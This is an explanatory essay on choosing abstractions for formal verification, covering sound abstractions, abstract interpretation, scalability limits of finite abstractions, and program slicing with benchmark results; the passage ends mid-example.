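# Choosing abstractions for the formal verification of complex and learning systems, and the limits of program slicing

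## What a formal proof covers and what an abstraction does

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that every behaviour of a computer system satisfies a stated property. A proof covers even the runs that nobody thought to test. Engineers have applied formal verification to operating-system kernels, compilers, communication protocols and air traffic control, and researchers would like to apply it to robots and to controllers that contain neural networks.

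A formal proof is almost always about a simpler model of a system, because a real machine has far more states than anyone can examine and most of its detail has no bearing on the property being proved. The model is called an abstraction, and the system it represents is called the concrete system. Anyone verifying a large system must find an abstraction or judge one that somebody else built. An obvious candidate is program slicing, which deletes the parts of a program that cannot affect a chosen variable, statement or property. Whether slicing or any other method is suitable depends on what the abstraction has to preserve.

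### States and properties

A state consists of the value of every variable in a system at one moment and the point the program has reached. A transition is a step from one state to another. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) represents a system as a triple M = (S, I, R), where S is the set of states, I ⊆ S the set of initial states, and R ⊆ S × S the set of permitted transitions. A run is a sequence of states that starts in I and follows R at every step. Several transitions may leave the same state, since a system usually has inputs it does not control.

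A safety property means that something bad never happens: two trains are never on the same stretch of track. If a run breaks a safety property, there is an identifiable moment at which it does so. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens: a waiting train eventually gets a green signal. No finite record of a run can refute that, because the signal might still turn green tomorrow. (Add a deadline, "within sixty seconds", and it becomes a safety property, because the sixty-first second is an identifiable bad moment.)

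Safety and liveness need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If no bad state satisfies the invariant, the system can never reach one. To prove liveness, one typically looks for a quantity that keeps falling until the desired event happens but cannot fall forever.

### Model checking, theorem proving and static analysis

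A model checker is a program that takes a model and a property and explores every state the model can reach. If it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, a run that leads step by step from an initial state to the fault. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) lists automation and counterexamples among the method's main strengths. Its main weakness is state explosion, the exponential growth in the number of states as components or variables are added. Ten 32-bit variables give 2³²⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁶. Symbolic methods, which represent a whole set of states by one formula, make it possible to check much larger models, but state explosion still limits them.

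In theorem proving, a person writes the proof, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. The argument can be as intricate as it needs to be, and the state space can be infinite, but writing the proof takes a lot of labour. Donaldson (2026), looking back on a career in the field, cites the seL4 operating-system kernel, where 8,700 lines of C needed about 165,000 lines of proof, or nineteen for every line of code. Language models are now reducing that work. Donaldson saw a sharp improvement in formal proof with the frontier models of late 2025, and nobody has to trust a model's proof, because an independent checker will reject a wrong one. He is less hopeful about model checking, because even a capable language model does not shrink a system's state space.

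A static analyser examines the text of a program, without running it, for faults such as access to unallocated memory. It is usually automatic and needs little expertise to use. It can miss a real fault or warn of one that cannot occur. Fisher and colleagues list both as weaknesses of static analysis in general. That is true of ordinary tools, but some analysers guarantee that they miss no fault of the kinds they look for, and they give unnecessary warnings as a result.

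Cousot (2008) explains in *Abstract Interpretation* that no algorithm can settle every non-trivial question about every program, so an automatic tool must, on some programs, run forever, miss errors or raise false alarms. A safety proof requires a tool that misses no errors, so the tool will sometimes run forever or raise false alarms.

### When a proof carries over

Suppose that a function h assigns to each concrete state an abstract state. Typically h sends many concrete states to the same abstract one, which is where the saving comes from. The abstraction is sound if it meets two conditions:

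1. If s is an initial state of the system, then h(s) is an initial state of the abstraction.
2. If the system can step from s to t, then the abstraction can step from h(s) to h(t).

Every concrete step thus has an abstract counterpart. An abstract state counts as bad if at least one of the concrete states it represents is bad. If the concrete system has a run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that ends in a bad state, then by the two conditions h(s₀), h(s₁), …, h(sₙ) is a run of the abstraction that ends in a bad abstract state. So if a model checker shows that the abstraction has no run to a bad state, the concrete system has none either, and nobody has to check the concrete states one by one.

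A property can fail in the abstraction even though it holds in the concrete system. The abstraction has a step from a to b if at least one concrete state represented by a can step to one represented by b. The next abstract step, from b to c, may come from a different concrete state represented by b. The abstraction can therefore chain together steps that no single concrete run takes in sequence. A violation that arises this way is called a false alarm, or spurious counterexample.

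*Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. An abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go", so the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. The real light always turns red again, but this property fails in the abstraction, which has a run that stays on "go" forever.

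That claim is a liveness property, and the theory does cover liveness. Clarke and colleagues proved in 1994 that if a claim about all runs holds for an abstraction of this kind, it also holds for the system. The result does not extend to claims that some run exists. The abstraction may have a run that leads to a safe shutdown even if the system has none.

### A counter that never reaches 7

If a 32-bit counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, wrapping round when it passes its largest value, it obviously never equals 7. But a model checker that visited the states one at a time would have to go through 2,147,483,648 of them to confirm this.

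The claim that the counter is not 7 holds in every run, but it is not an invariant in the sense above, because the value 5 satisfies it and leads to 7 one step later. A proof needs a stronger condition that also excludes 5. Evenness is enough, since 7 is odd too. The counter starts even, adding 2 keeps it even, and so does wrapping round, because 2³² is even.

Tracking only whether the counter is even or odd turns this argument into a search through two abstract states. The abstraction starts in "even", and the only step from there leads back to "even", so it never reaches "odd", the state that includes the forbidden value 7. Because the abstraction is sound, meaning that it covers everything the real counter can do, the counter never reaches 7 either.

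The sign abstraction tracks only whether the counter is "zero", "positive" or "negative". It starts in "zero" and moves to "positive" after one step, since 0 + 2 = 2. Because 7 is also positive, a sound checker must then report a possible violation. The report is a false alarm, since the real counter is at 2 and will never reach 7. The sign abstraction meets both conditions for soundness and has one more state than the parity abstraction, but it cannot prove this claim.

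One remedy is refinement, which means adding detail back until the false alarm goes away; algorithms can do some of this automatically. *Abstract Program Slicing* (2016) describes a combined domain that records sign and parity together. There the counter moves from "zero" to "positive and even", and 7 is out of reach again. (The sign contributes nothing here, so a sensible person would drop it.)

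Parity is also too coarse to prove some true claims. If the counter adds 4 instead, it never equals 6, but parity raises a false alarm because the counter is always even and so is 6. The remainder on division by 4 proves the claim, because the counter always has remainder 0, while 6 has remainder 2. In 1994, Clarke and colleagues recommended remainders modulo an integer as one of several abstractions for arithmetic. They used their collection of abstractions to verify systems including an arithmetic circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

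### Abstract interpretation

In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory called abstract interpretation, in which a program is run on descriptions of values instead of on the values themselves. *Structural abstract interpretation, A formal study using Coq* (2008) introduces the approach with the descriptions "even" and "odd". Even plus even gives even, even plus odd gives odd, and the other operations have similar rules. If one branch of a conditional leaves a variable even and the other leaves it odd, the analyser needs another description, meaning "could be anything".

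Two functions connect the descriptions to the values. The function γ maps a description to the set of all values that fit it, so γ(even) is the set of even numbers. The function α maps a set of values to the most precise description that covers it, so α({0, 2, 4}) is "even" and α({1, 2}) is "could be anything". For any set of values C and any description a, α(C) must be at least as precise as a exactly when C ⊆ γ(a). Mathematicians call such a pair of functions a Galois connection.

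An analysis is called complete if its abstract operations are as precise as the descriptions allow. According to *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025), a complete analysis cannot raise false alarms about properties that the descriptions can express. Parity is complete for addition, because the parities of two numbers determine the parity of their sum. It still failed on the counter that adds 4, because "the counter equals 6" cannot be expressed in terms of even and odd.

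A static analyser in the Linux kernel uses abstract interpretation to check the safety of small programs, in a format called BPF, that users load into the kernel. *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers* (2021) concerns one of the analyser's domains, in which each bit of a number is 0, 1 or unknown. In this domain, the counter that adds 2 would be 31 unknown bits followed by a 0.

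### Deleting, merging and bounding

Merging states, as parity does, is only one way to simplify a system. Suppose the counter is part of a larger program that logs each value and gets the amount to add from a separate sensor driver.

Program slicing can delete the log because the log cannot affect the counter. It works out from the program's text which parts can influence which others. In the ideal case, the counter takes exactly the same values in the slice as in the original program, so the deletion causes no false alarms. But slicing can remove only parts that have no influence on the counter, so it cannot remove the driver, which has some.

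One can replace the driver's code with a bound on its behaviour, assuming only that it returns an even number. The argument that the counter never reaches 7 then holds for any driver that meets this bound, however complicated its code. The proof remains conditional until someone shows that the real driver does return even numbers. Clarke and colleagues describe an earlier technique, localization reduction, that sets no bound and lets selected variables take arbitrary values. This is safe without further argument, but it doesn't work here because an arbitrary addition can take the counter to 7 in one step.

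Donaldson used bounding on a large scale in GPUVerify, a tool that looks for data races in programs for graphics processors. Such a program may run thousands of threads, but a data race is a conflict between two threads over one memory location. GPUVerify therefore keeps an arbitrary pair of threads and over-approximates what the others might do to shared memory. This was enough for most programs in real benchmark suites. GPUVerify gave false alarms where the absence of a race depended on values that other threads had written, because the abstraction drops those values.

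### What the model leaves out

Suppose the bare counter now adds 3 at each step, and the claim is again that it never equals 7. If we model the counter as an ordinary whole number, the claim holds, because every value is a multiple of 3 and 7 is not. On a real 32-bit counter, the claim is false. The counter wraps round twice and reaches 7 at step 2,863,311,533, which takes about 33 days at a thousand steps a second. The proof is correct for the model, but the model has no transition for wrapping round, so it breaks the second condition for soundness. Checking inside the model could not have revealed this.

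Cousot likewise notes that model checking may be sound on the model but unsound on the system, and that people often leave the step from system to model implicit. Fisher and colleagues write that a system model is necessarily incomplete, and that engineers should therefore validate results about it against the actual environment.

GPUVerify's proofs did not cover the compiler that turns the verified program into machine code, and when Donaldson gave talks about the tool, people often asked whether that compiler could be trusted. He later began randomly testing compilers for graphics processors, and his team found bugs that affected every combination of processor and driver they tried.

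People write the property too, and Donaldson warns that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in it. If someone types 17 where the requirement was 7, the proof for the counter that adds 2 still succeeds, but it proves the property for 17 instead of 7.

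## Why the choice of abstraction decides whether a proof is possible

Even when the property is right and the model is faithful, a proof can be infeasible because the model is too large to check. The usual way to make a finite model of a physical system is to divide the range of each variable into intervals, which turns the state space into a grid whose cells are the abstract states. A car on a straight road has two variables, position and speed, and ten intervals for each give 100 cells. A drone has twelve variables (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation), and ten intervals for each give 10¹² cells. A checker that handled a million cells a second would need about twelve days to check them all. Ten intervals is also very coarse, since each position interval on a 100-metre course would be ten metres long. Halving the width of every interval multiplies the number of cells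 by 2¹², or 4,096, and increases the checking time to about 130 years.

A neural network that reads even small images has too many possible inputs to enumerate. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Avoiding enumeration doesn't make the problem easy, because verification is NP-complete for common types of network.

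The number of states in a software system grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten processes with 100 states each have 10²⁰ joint states. If the processes are identical and each can communicate with every other, a checker can treat rearrangements of them as the same state, which reduces the number of states by a factor of up to 10!, or about 3.6 million. Donaldson points out that this reduction depends on how the processes are connected. For processes in a ring, the factor grows only linearly with their number, so it would be about ten here, and a system without symmetry gives no reduction.

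A system with a large state space can still be verified. Two abstract states were enough for the 32-bit counter, and Clarke and colleagues verified a circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ concrete states. Both proofs depended on an abstraction that suited the claim. *Exploiting Hierarchy in the Abstraction-Based Verification of Statecharts Using SMT Solvers* (2017) describes the difficulty as finding an abstraction fine enough to prove the requirement but coarse enough to reduce the computation needed to check it. Such an abstraction may not exist for some systems and claims.

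### A limit on finite abstractions

*An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) proves that, for a broad class of systems, there is a limit on scalability that no division of the state space can beat. The limit applies to cleverer divisions as well as to grids, which engineers have long known scale badly.

The system considered here has n continuous variables and moves from each state x to a single next state f(x), with no randomness or outside inputs. A sound abstraction divides its states into N cells.

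From a given starting state, the system has one run of l states. The abstraction has a set of possible runs, since it records only the cell in which the run began. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer take the run in this set furthest from the true run and compute the squared distance between the two, averaged over the l states. They then average this over all starting states, weighted by their probability. The result is the distortion, D. If D is small, the abstraction's runs stay close to the system's on average.

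This has the same mathematics as lossy compression, with the starting cell as the compressed file and the set of abstract runs as the decompressed output. Information theory already had a lower bound on the error when the output is a single point. To extend it to sets, Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer replace each set of runs by its centre. They show that the squared worst deviation is at least the squared distance from the true run to the centre plus the squared radius of the set. The known bound applies to the distance. The radius cannot always be small either, because N sets must together cover all the system's runs.

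In its simplest version, the result is

D ≥ C · N^(−2/n)

where C depends on the system and the length of the run but not on N:

C = (1/l) · c^(−2/n) · [ (n/2) · (e^(h − n/2) / Γ(1 + n/2))^(2/n) + e^(2h∞/n) ]

Here h is the entropy of the runs, which measures how widely they spread out, and h∞ is a stricter measure that depends only on where the runs are densest. The constant c limits how much of the set of runs can fit inside a ball of a given size, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. More complicated dynamics give a higher entropy, a larger C and therefore a larger minimum error.

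The exponent has the largest effect on the bound. Halving the typical error divides D by four, which multiplies the smallest N that the bound allows by 2ⁿ. With twelve variables, that factor is 4,096, the same as for the grid.

The doubling map is a simple case where the lower bound can be compared with the true optimum. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 goes to 0.6 and then to 0.2. Any uncertainty about the starting point doubles at each step. The best possible abstraction cuts the range into N equal intervals, and for runs of l states its distortion is D = 7(4^l − 1)/(36·l·N²) when N is a multiple of 2^(l−1). For runs of five states, 160 intervals give a D of about 0.0016, which corresponds to an error of about 0.04 per state. For runs of ten states, the same accuracy requires 3,584 intervals. With a value of c suited to fine partitions,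 the lower bound is about half the true optimum, which is close for such a general result.

The distortion of an ordinary grid can be far above the lower bound. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer built grids of between a thousand and a million cells for a system with three variables, and the distortion was generally about 100 times the bound. With three variables, a gap that large means an abstraction with about a thousandth of the cells might be just as accurate. It is an open question whether one exists, because the bound may be loose for that system.

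Some systems largely avoid this problem. Suppose a system settles towards a resting point, and a quantity V, which behaves like the squared distance from that point, at least halves at every step. One can then replace the grid with nested shells, with V between 1 and 1/2 in the first, between 1/2 and 1/4 in the second, and so on for 20 shells around a core. Each step moves the system at least one shell inwards until it reaches the core. These 21 abstract states are enough to prove that after 20 steps the system is within about a thousandth of its greatest possible initial distance from the resting point, whether it has two variables or twelve. The shells track the early part of a run poorly, but this does not conflict with the theorem, because that part contributes little to the average over a long run.

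Someone still has to find V, as *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) points out for functions of this kind, called certificates. A certificate avoids the large finite model, but the hard part of the proof is then finding the certificate.

### Accuracy and proof

The theorem concerns how closely an abstraction follows a system, not whether it proves a given property. An abstract run under parity can be billions away from the real run of the 32-bit counter, yet parity proves that the counter never equals 7. Conversely, D is an average over starting states, so an abstraction with a low D may still be inaccurate at the unsafe states.

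The theorem also does not cover systems with random behaviour or outside inputs. It applies to a closed loop, meaning a controller together with the environment it acts on and senses, if nothing outside disturbs the loop, but not to a controller on its own. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer leave control inputs to future work.

For the systems it covers, the theorem rules out a small abstraction that is accurate about everything over a run of fixed length. It does not show that verifying high-dimensional systems is hopeless. A small abstraction has to be inaccurate about something, and the right choice of what depends on the property being verified. This seems to me the best theoretical case for regarding abstraction as the central bottleneck, though it is little evidence of what holds up actual projects.

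### Evidence from verification projects

*Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012) describes an attempt to prove core parts of PikeOS correct. PikeOS is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and avionics systems use it to keep several applications separate on one processor. The verification tool, VCC, checks one C function at a time. When a function calls another, VCC ignores the called function's code and relies on its contract, which states what the function requires and guarantees. Engineers write the contracts, and an automatic prover tries to prove that each function meets its contract.

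Baumann and colleagues include "Finding the Right Abstraction" in their list of issues. A good abstraction of a data structure has to keep the properties that the rest of the kernel relies on, but the source code alone was often not enough to identify them. These properties depended on how the kernel's functions used the structure, and Baumann and colleagues considered information from the system's developers vital. They warn that a poor abstraction can make verification impossible. The choice also depends on the prover, since one of two equivalent contracts for a square-root function may be much more useful than the other.

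Yet their paper is subtitled "Specification is the New Bottleneck". By specification they largely mean the contracts and invariants that VCC needs at the boundaries between functions. In parts of the memory manager, annotations outnumbered lines of code by five to one. VCC uses a function's contract in place of its code when it verifies the callers, so the contract is an abstraction of the function. As usual with abstractions, there is a trade-off, and a stronger contract makes the callers easier to verify but the function itself harder. Much of the specification bottleneck is therefore a problem of choosing abstractions.

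No abstraction can determine what a system should do where its specification is incomplete. According to the PikeOS manual, a call that changes a thread's priority returns the thread's previous priority. However, another thread can interrupt the call and change the priority in the meantime, and the manual's wording does not cover that case. Somebody has to decide what the call should return.

In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people with experience of deductive verification, in which a proof assistant or an automatic prover checks a program against its specification. They analysed 29 of the interviews. Fourteen of the 30 participants were students, mostly doctoral, 13 were senior researchers, and only nine worked in industry, although 27 of the interviews covered industrial projects. The interviewers asked open questions, such as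 which parts of verification were the most difficult or took the most time, and the team then counted how many people raised each topic.

| Difficulty | Interviewees who raised it (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Expertise that verification requires | 19 |
| Performance of automatic tools | 16 |
| Carrying out the proof | 12 |
| Keeping proofs up to date as code changes | 12 |
| Expressing requirements formally | 7 |
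| Finding the right level of abstraction | 6 |
| Finding the right strength of specification | 5 |
| Loop invariants | 2 |

By simple count, abstraction ranks well below performance and proof work. Six people found the right level of abstraction hard to choose. One of them explained that you "have to guess what you will need" and then make it precise enough to test against the rest of the system.

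The count probably understates the role of abstraction. Twelve interviewees structured their proofs as a series of increasingly detailed models, which Brugger and colleagues class as a form of abstraction. (Practitioners call this refinement, but it is unrelated to the refinement that removes false alarms.) The five who struggled with the strength of a specification faced the same trade-off as the PikeOS engineers. The study also left out model checking, where a poor abstraction does the most damage. Still, the interviewees work on deductive proofs every day and could have named abstraction as their main difficulty, but most of them talked about other things.

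### Specification, proof search and the environment

The disagreement about bottlenecks is partly about terminology. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) divides the difficulty into a computational bottleneck, which includes state explosion, and a specification bottleneck, which covers precise properties, assumptions about the environment, invariants and verification models. The properties describe what the system should do, but the assumptions, invariants and models are a matter of abstraction because they determine what the proof keeps and drops.

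Learned components often lack a stated property to prove. Nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) notes that neural networks typically have no specification. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) describes the lack of clear requirements as a significant bottleneck for new kinds of autonomous systems in general. The property has to be specified before choosing an abstraction, because without it there is no way to tell which details the abstraction should keep.

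*PROMISE* (2026) instead treats the work of constructing proofs as a central challenge. Plenty of evidence supports this too. Donaldson cites CompCert, a verified C compiler with about 6,000 lines of compiler code and 32,000 lines of proof. He also cites a study of large verification projects which suggests that proof size grows with the square of statement size.

Finding a proof is a separate problem from choosing a suitable abstraction, and it can be the harder one. GPUVerify had a good abstraction, an arbitrary pair of threads, but Donaldson concluded that the unpredictability of its automatic reasoning ultimately limited the tool. Even an optimisation that simplified the program under verification could make some cases much slower, often for no apparent reason.

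But some of that unpredictability lay in the search for invariants, where the distinction doesn't hold because an invariant is itself an abstraction. For example, "the counter is even" keeps one fact about the state and drops the rest.

If language models make proof search much easier, the balance between these bottlenecks will shift. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write proofs about system designs, predicts that abstraction will be key to scaling proofs. The agents would recover a high-level design from a detailed model and prove that the layers agree, instead of reasoning about all the detail at once. This prediction is an opinion, but it fits Donaldson's view that language models help with proofs but cannot shrink a state space.

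Donaldson may be too pessimistic on the second point. A language model can propose an abstraction with fewer states, and the hardware survey already lists invariants and verification models among the things language models can generate. A proposed abstraction still needs an independent proof that it is sound.

The environment can also be abstracted. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018) treats a system's openness as an obstacle to verification, because verifying an open system requires formalising how it interacts with some abstraction of its surroundings. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) treats exhaustive verification of an autonomous system together with its real environment as impossible, and replaces the environment with a coarse over-approximation.

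Choosing such a model is a problem of abstraction. Nobody can prove that a moving car will avoid pedestrians if the model of the street allows them to appear anywhere at any speed, but a proof may be possible if the model keeps their speed below two metres a second.

A model of an environment, such as a street, has to be checked by observation. One can prove that an abstraction covers a program because the program's text and the rules of its language define what it can do, but no such text exists for a street. *Assured Autonomy* adds that the environments of autonomous systems are partly unknown and can change unpredictably. For example, people have to watch pedestrians to find out whether they ever exceed two metres a second, and they do when they run.

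## Computing a program slice and measuring what it saves

Program slicing automatically builds part of an abstraction from a program's text alone, which is possible because the text determines what can influence what. Mark Weiser introduced slicing in the early 1980s as a debugging aid, because a programmer who sees a wrong value wants to read only the code that could have produced it. Verifiers slice the program first, then try to prove the property of the code that remains.

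### What a slice preserves

Weiser's slicing criterion consists of a program location and a set of variables. A slice may omit an instruction only if the instruction doesn't affect how often the program reaches that location or the values of those variables each time it does.

Beckert, Bormer and colleagues (2019), in *Using Relational Verification for Program Slicing*, turn this into an exact test. The original program and the candidate slice start from the same initial state, and each records the values of the chosen variables every time it reaches the chosen location. The candidate is a valid slice if the two lists of values are identical for every initial state. Weiser's definition required this only for initial states where the original program terminates, but Beckert and colleagues drop that restriction.

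In verification, the location is usually an assertion, a statement that signals an error if its condition is false. By the stricter definition, the assertion fails in a valid slice exactly when it fails in the original program, so checking the slice produces no false alarms and misses no errors.

### Building the graph and walking back

In the program below, a loop adds 2 to the counter c on each pass. The program also adds up the counter's values and prints the total.

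```
1   n = input()
2   c = 0
3   total = 0
4   i = 0
5   while i < n:
6       c = c + 2
7       total = total + c
8       i = i + 1
9   print(total)
10  assert c != 7
```

The criterion is c at line 10. The slicer first builds a dependence graph, in which each line is a node and each edge shows that one line can influence another. Chalupa and Strejček define the two kinds of edge in *Evaluation of Program Slicing in Software Verification* as follows.

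A line has a data dependence on another if, in some run, it reads a value that the other wrote. Line 10 reads c, which line 2 or line 6 may have written, so it depends on both.

Control dependence concerns whether a line runs at all. Line n post-dominates line m if every path from m to the end of the program passes through n. Line n is then control dependent on line b if two conditions hold:

1. There is a path from b to n on which n post-dominates every line after b.
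2. Line n does not post-dominate b, unless n and b are the same line.

In other words, b is the nearest point at which the program can still take a route that avoids n. Line 6 is control dependent on line 5, because the loop test determines whether c goes up again. Line 10 is not control dependent on line 5, because the program reaches it whenever the loop ends.

| Line | Data dependences | Control dependences |
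|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 4, 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 2, 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 3, 6, 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 4, 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 3, 7 | none |
| 10 | 2, 6 | none |

Lines 1 to 4 depend on nothing. Some lines depend on themselves, because a line in a loop can read a value it wrote in the previous iteration.

The slicer now works backwards from line 10. The data dependences lead to lines 2 and 6. Line 6 leads to the loop test at line 5, which leads to lines 1, 4 and 8. These lead to no new lines, so the slice consists of lines 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10. The slicer deletes lines 3, 7 and 9, which deal with the total. Line 7 reads c, but it can be deleted because nothing it writes affects c.

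The first step is harder for real programs. A C program often reads and writes memory through pointers, so the slicer must work out which memory each pointer may refer to. If it cannot rule out a dependence, it adds an edge, and the slice grows.

Verification tasks also contain assumptions, statements such as assume(x > 0) that restrict which runs the verifier considers. An assumption writes to no variable, so an ordinary dependence graph has no edge from a later assertion back to it. If the slicer deletes assume(x > 0), a later assertion that x is positive can fail. Chalupa and Strejček avoid this by making every assumption an additional slicing criterion. This keeps some irrelevant code, but usually not much, because most assumptions are near the start of a program and restrict its inputs.

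### Loops that never end

The definition of control dependence above considers only paths that reach the end of the program, so it ignores that a loop may run forever. If line 10 asserted something about n alone, the slice would be just lines 1 and 10. Leaving out the loop does no harm here, because i goes up until it reaches n and the loop ends. But if a program has an endless loop followed by an assertion that always fails, it never reaches the assertion. The slice contains only the assertion, so a checker reports a violation that cannot happen in the original program.

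Deleting a loop can make unreachable code reachable, but not the reverse. A safety proof of the slice therefore still holds for the original program, and the only drawback is false alarms. Sallai, Hajdu and colleagues (2017) write in *Towards Evaluating Size Reduction Techniques for Software Model Checking* that if the slice is faulty, the original program is too, but this is true only if every deleted loop terminates.

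A stricter kind of control dependence removes these false alarms. Under this definition, a line depends on a branching line if one outcome of the branch guarantees that the line runs and another allows a path, possibly endless, that never reaches it. Line 10 now depends on the loop test, because the graph allows an endless path round the loop. For an assertion about n alone, the slice grows from two lines to five (1, 4, 5, 8 and 10). The stricter slicer has to keep the test and counter of every loop on a path from the start of the program to the assertion, including the many loops that obviously end.

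### Cutting more than the graph allows

Slices are often larger than they need to be, and Weiser showed that no algorithm can always find the smallest one. For example, a program might set c to 0, run a subprogram Q that never touches c, set c to 1, and then reach the criterion, which is the value of c. If Q finishes, every valid slice must keep the line that sets c to 1. If Q never finishes, the smallest slice omits that line because the program never reaches it. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice would therefore determine whether Q finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

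Some methods nevertheless cut more than an ordinary slicer. Thin slicing follows only data dependences and replaces each condition in the original program with an arbitrary choice. For the counter program, the thin slice keeps lines 2, 6 and 10 and a loop that may stop at any time. It drops the variables n and i, but we can still prove that c is never 7, because c is even however many times the loop runs.

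Thin slices produce more false alarms. Suppose line 10 asserted that i is at least n. That is true in the original program, because the loop ends only when i < n is false. The thin slice can leave the loop early, so a checker reports a violation. The verifier must then restore the loop test and rerun the check.

Sallai and colleagues tested thin slicing on nine C programs from a verification competition. In most cases the thin slices started out smaller than ordinary slices, but the two were about the same size once refinement had removed the false alarms. The choice of programs probably contributed to this, because their assertions only declared an error and contained no variables. A thin slicer therefore had no data dependences to follow, and refinement had to add back everything that mattered. Still, one program could be verified within the three-minute limit in only one of 16 configurations,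 and that configuration used thin slicing.

Semantic slicing takes account of what instructions do, as well as which variables they read and write. Beckert and colleagues give the example of a loop that sets x to a secret value h on every round except the last, when it sets x to 42. If the loop runs at least once, x is 42 when it ends, so the assignment of h is irrelevant. A dependence graph can't show this, because it contains a path on which the assignment of h comes last.

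Their method replaces some instructions with ones that do nothing, then uses an automatic prover to try to show that the result is a valid slice. The prover looks for conditions that relate the states of the original program and the candidate slice at matching points. If it finds suitable ones, the two programs run in step and agree on the chosen variables at the chosen location. This is easier than proving two unrelated programs equivalent, since the candidate has almost the same structure as the original.

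Finding the candidate slice is the slow part. For a function of 20 instructions, trying every possible deletion took 647 seconds and 26,894 calls to the prover, and gave a slice of 16 instructions. Trying one deletion at a time took less than a second and gave a slice of 17, but this method misses instructions that can only be deleted together, such as one that adds 50 to x followed by one that subtracts 50. The prover can also time out, and it cannot verify the deletion of a whole loop, even an empty one. When the slice is used for verification, showing that it is valid may be as hard as proving the property.

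Weiser's condition is also stricter than a proof requires. *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* (Schröer, Haase and Katoen, 2025) defines slices by what they guarantee about verification. If a "verification-witnessing" slice satisfies the specification, so does the original program, although the two may compute different values.

Their example is a network that sends each packet along one of two routes, each with probability one half. One route is perfect and the other loses 0.05% of packets, and the claim is that at least 99% arrive. The slice drops the probabilities and allows either route to be chosen every time. Even if every packet takes the worse route, 99.95% arrive, so the claim holds for the slice and therefore for the network. The proof doesn't use the network's actual delivery rate of 99.975%. Schröer and colleagues prove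 that if a program verifies after assumption-like statements are removed, the original program is correct too. Removing these statements can cause false alarms, as with the deleted assumptions earlier, but it cannot make a false claim provable.

### Measurements on conventional software

An ordinary slice keeps about 30% of a program on average, according to Binkley, Gold and Harman's 2007 study of slice sizes, which Sallai and colleagues cite. However, lines of code are a poor measure of verification effort. In the counter program, deleting three lines removes one variable. If the variables are 32 bits long, this divides the number of possible combinations of values by about four billion. The three remaining variables still have about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations, so a checker that visited states one by one would still fail.

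A better measure is how many programs a verifier can decide with and without slicing. Earlier evaluations had mostly used ten programs or fewer. Chalupa and Strejček used 6,571 C programs from the 2019 Competition on Software Verification, each with a marked error location that was already known to be reachable or unreachable. They ran five verification tools that work in different ways and gave each 15 minutes of processor time per program, including slicing. The table gives the number of correct answers under three conditions, and its last column gives the number of false alarms under the same conditions.

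| Tool | No slicing | Standard slicing | Loop-preserving slicing | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPAchecker | 1,339 | 1,666 | 1,513 | 13 / 44 / 14 |
| DIVINE | 1,185 | 1,414 | 1,317 | 1 / 35 / 4 |
| KLEE | 1,972 | 2,502 | 2,109 | 0 / 43 / 4 |
| SeaHorn | 3,096 | 3,393 | 3,162 | 580 / 627 / 589 |
| SMACK | 3,134 | 3,135 | 3,023 | 235 / 282 / 259 |

Standard slicing increased the number of correct answers by 27% for KLEE, 24% for CPAchecker, 19% for DIVINE and 10% for SeaHorn. It did not change SMACK's total, and most of the programs on which SMACK did better without slicing crashed with a compilation error when sliced. KLEE gained most on programs with no reachable error, where its correct answers rose from 799 to 1,364.

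Each tool also reported 31 to 47 more false alarms with standard slicing, mostly because the slicer had deleted infinite loops. Loop-preserving slicing avoided most of these but lost much of the gain. Chalupa and Strejček write that the loop-preserving version is needed for correctness, but they consider the standard one worth using too, since a verifier can replay each reported violation on the original program and discard those that don't occur. Their experiment did not include this step.

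In theory, slicing cannot hide a reachable error, but SeaHorn missed 23 errors without slicing and 32 with standard slicing. Chalupa and Strejček list bugs in the verification tools, bugs in the slicer and mislabelled programs as possible sources of wrong answers.

These experiments compare verification with and without slicing, but many verifiers already refine a coarse abstraction automatically. *Abstraction Refinement for Model Checking* (Lemberger, 2018) tested slicing and refinement with symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of particular inputs. Of 5,590 C programs, symbolic execution settled 787 correctly on its own, 1,477 with slicing and 2,527 with refinement. With both, it settled 2,062, fewer than with refinement alone.

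For some programs, the analysis finishes only if slicing and refinement are combined. In one of Lemberger's examples, a loop counts x down, a test leads to an error only if x and y are both negative, and a second loop follows on the branch that avoids the error. Since y is 1 at the test, x doesn't matter. Refinement alone detects this and ignores the first loop, but because it tracks y, it then follows the second loop forever. Slicing alone deletes the second loop, which cannot lead to the error, but keeps the first because the test reads x.

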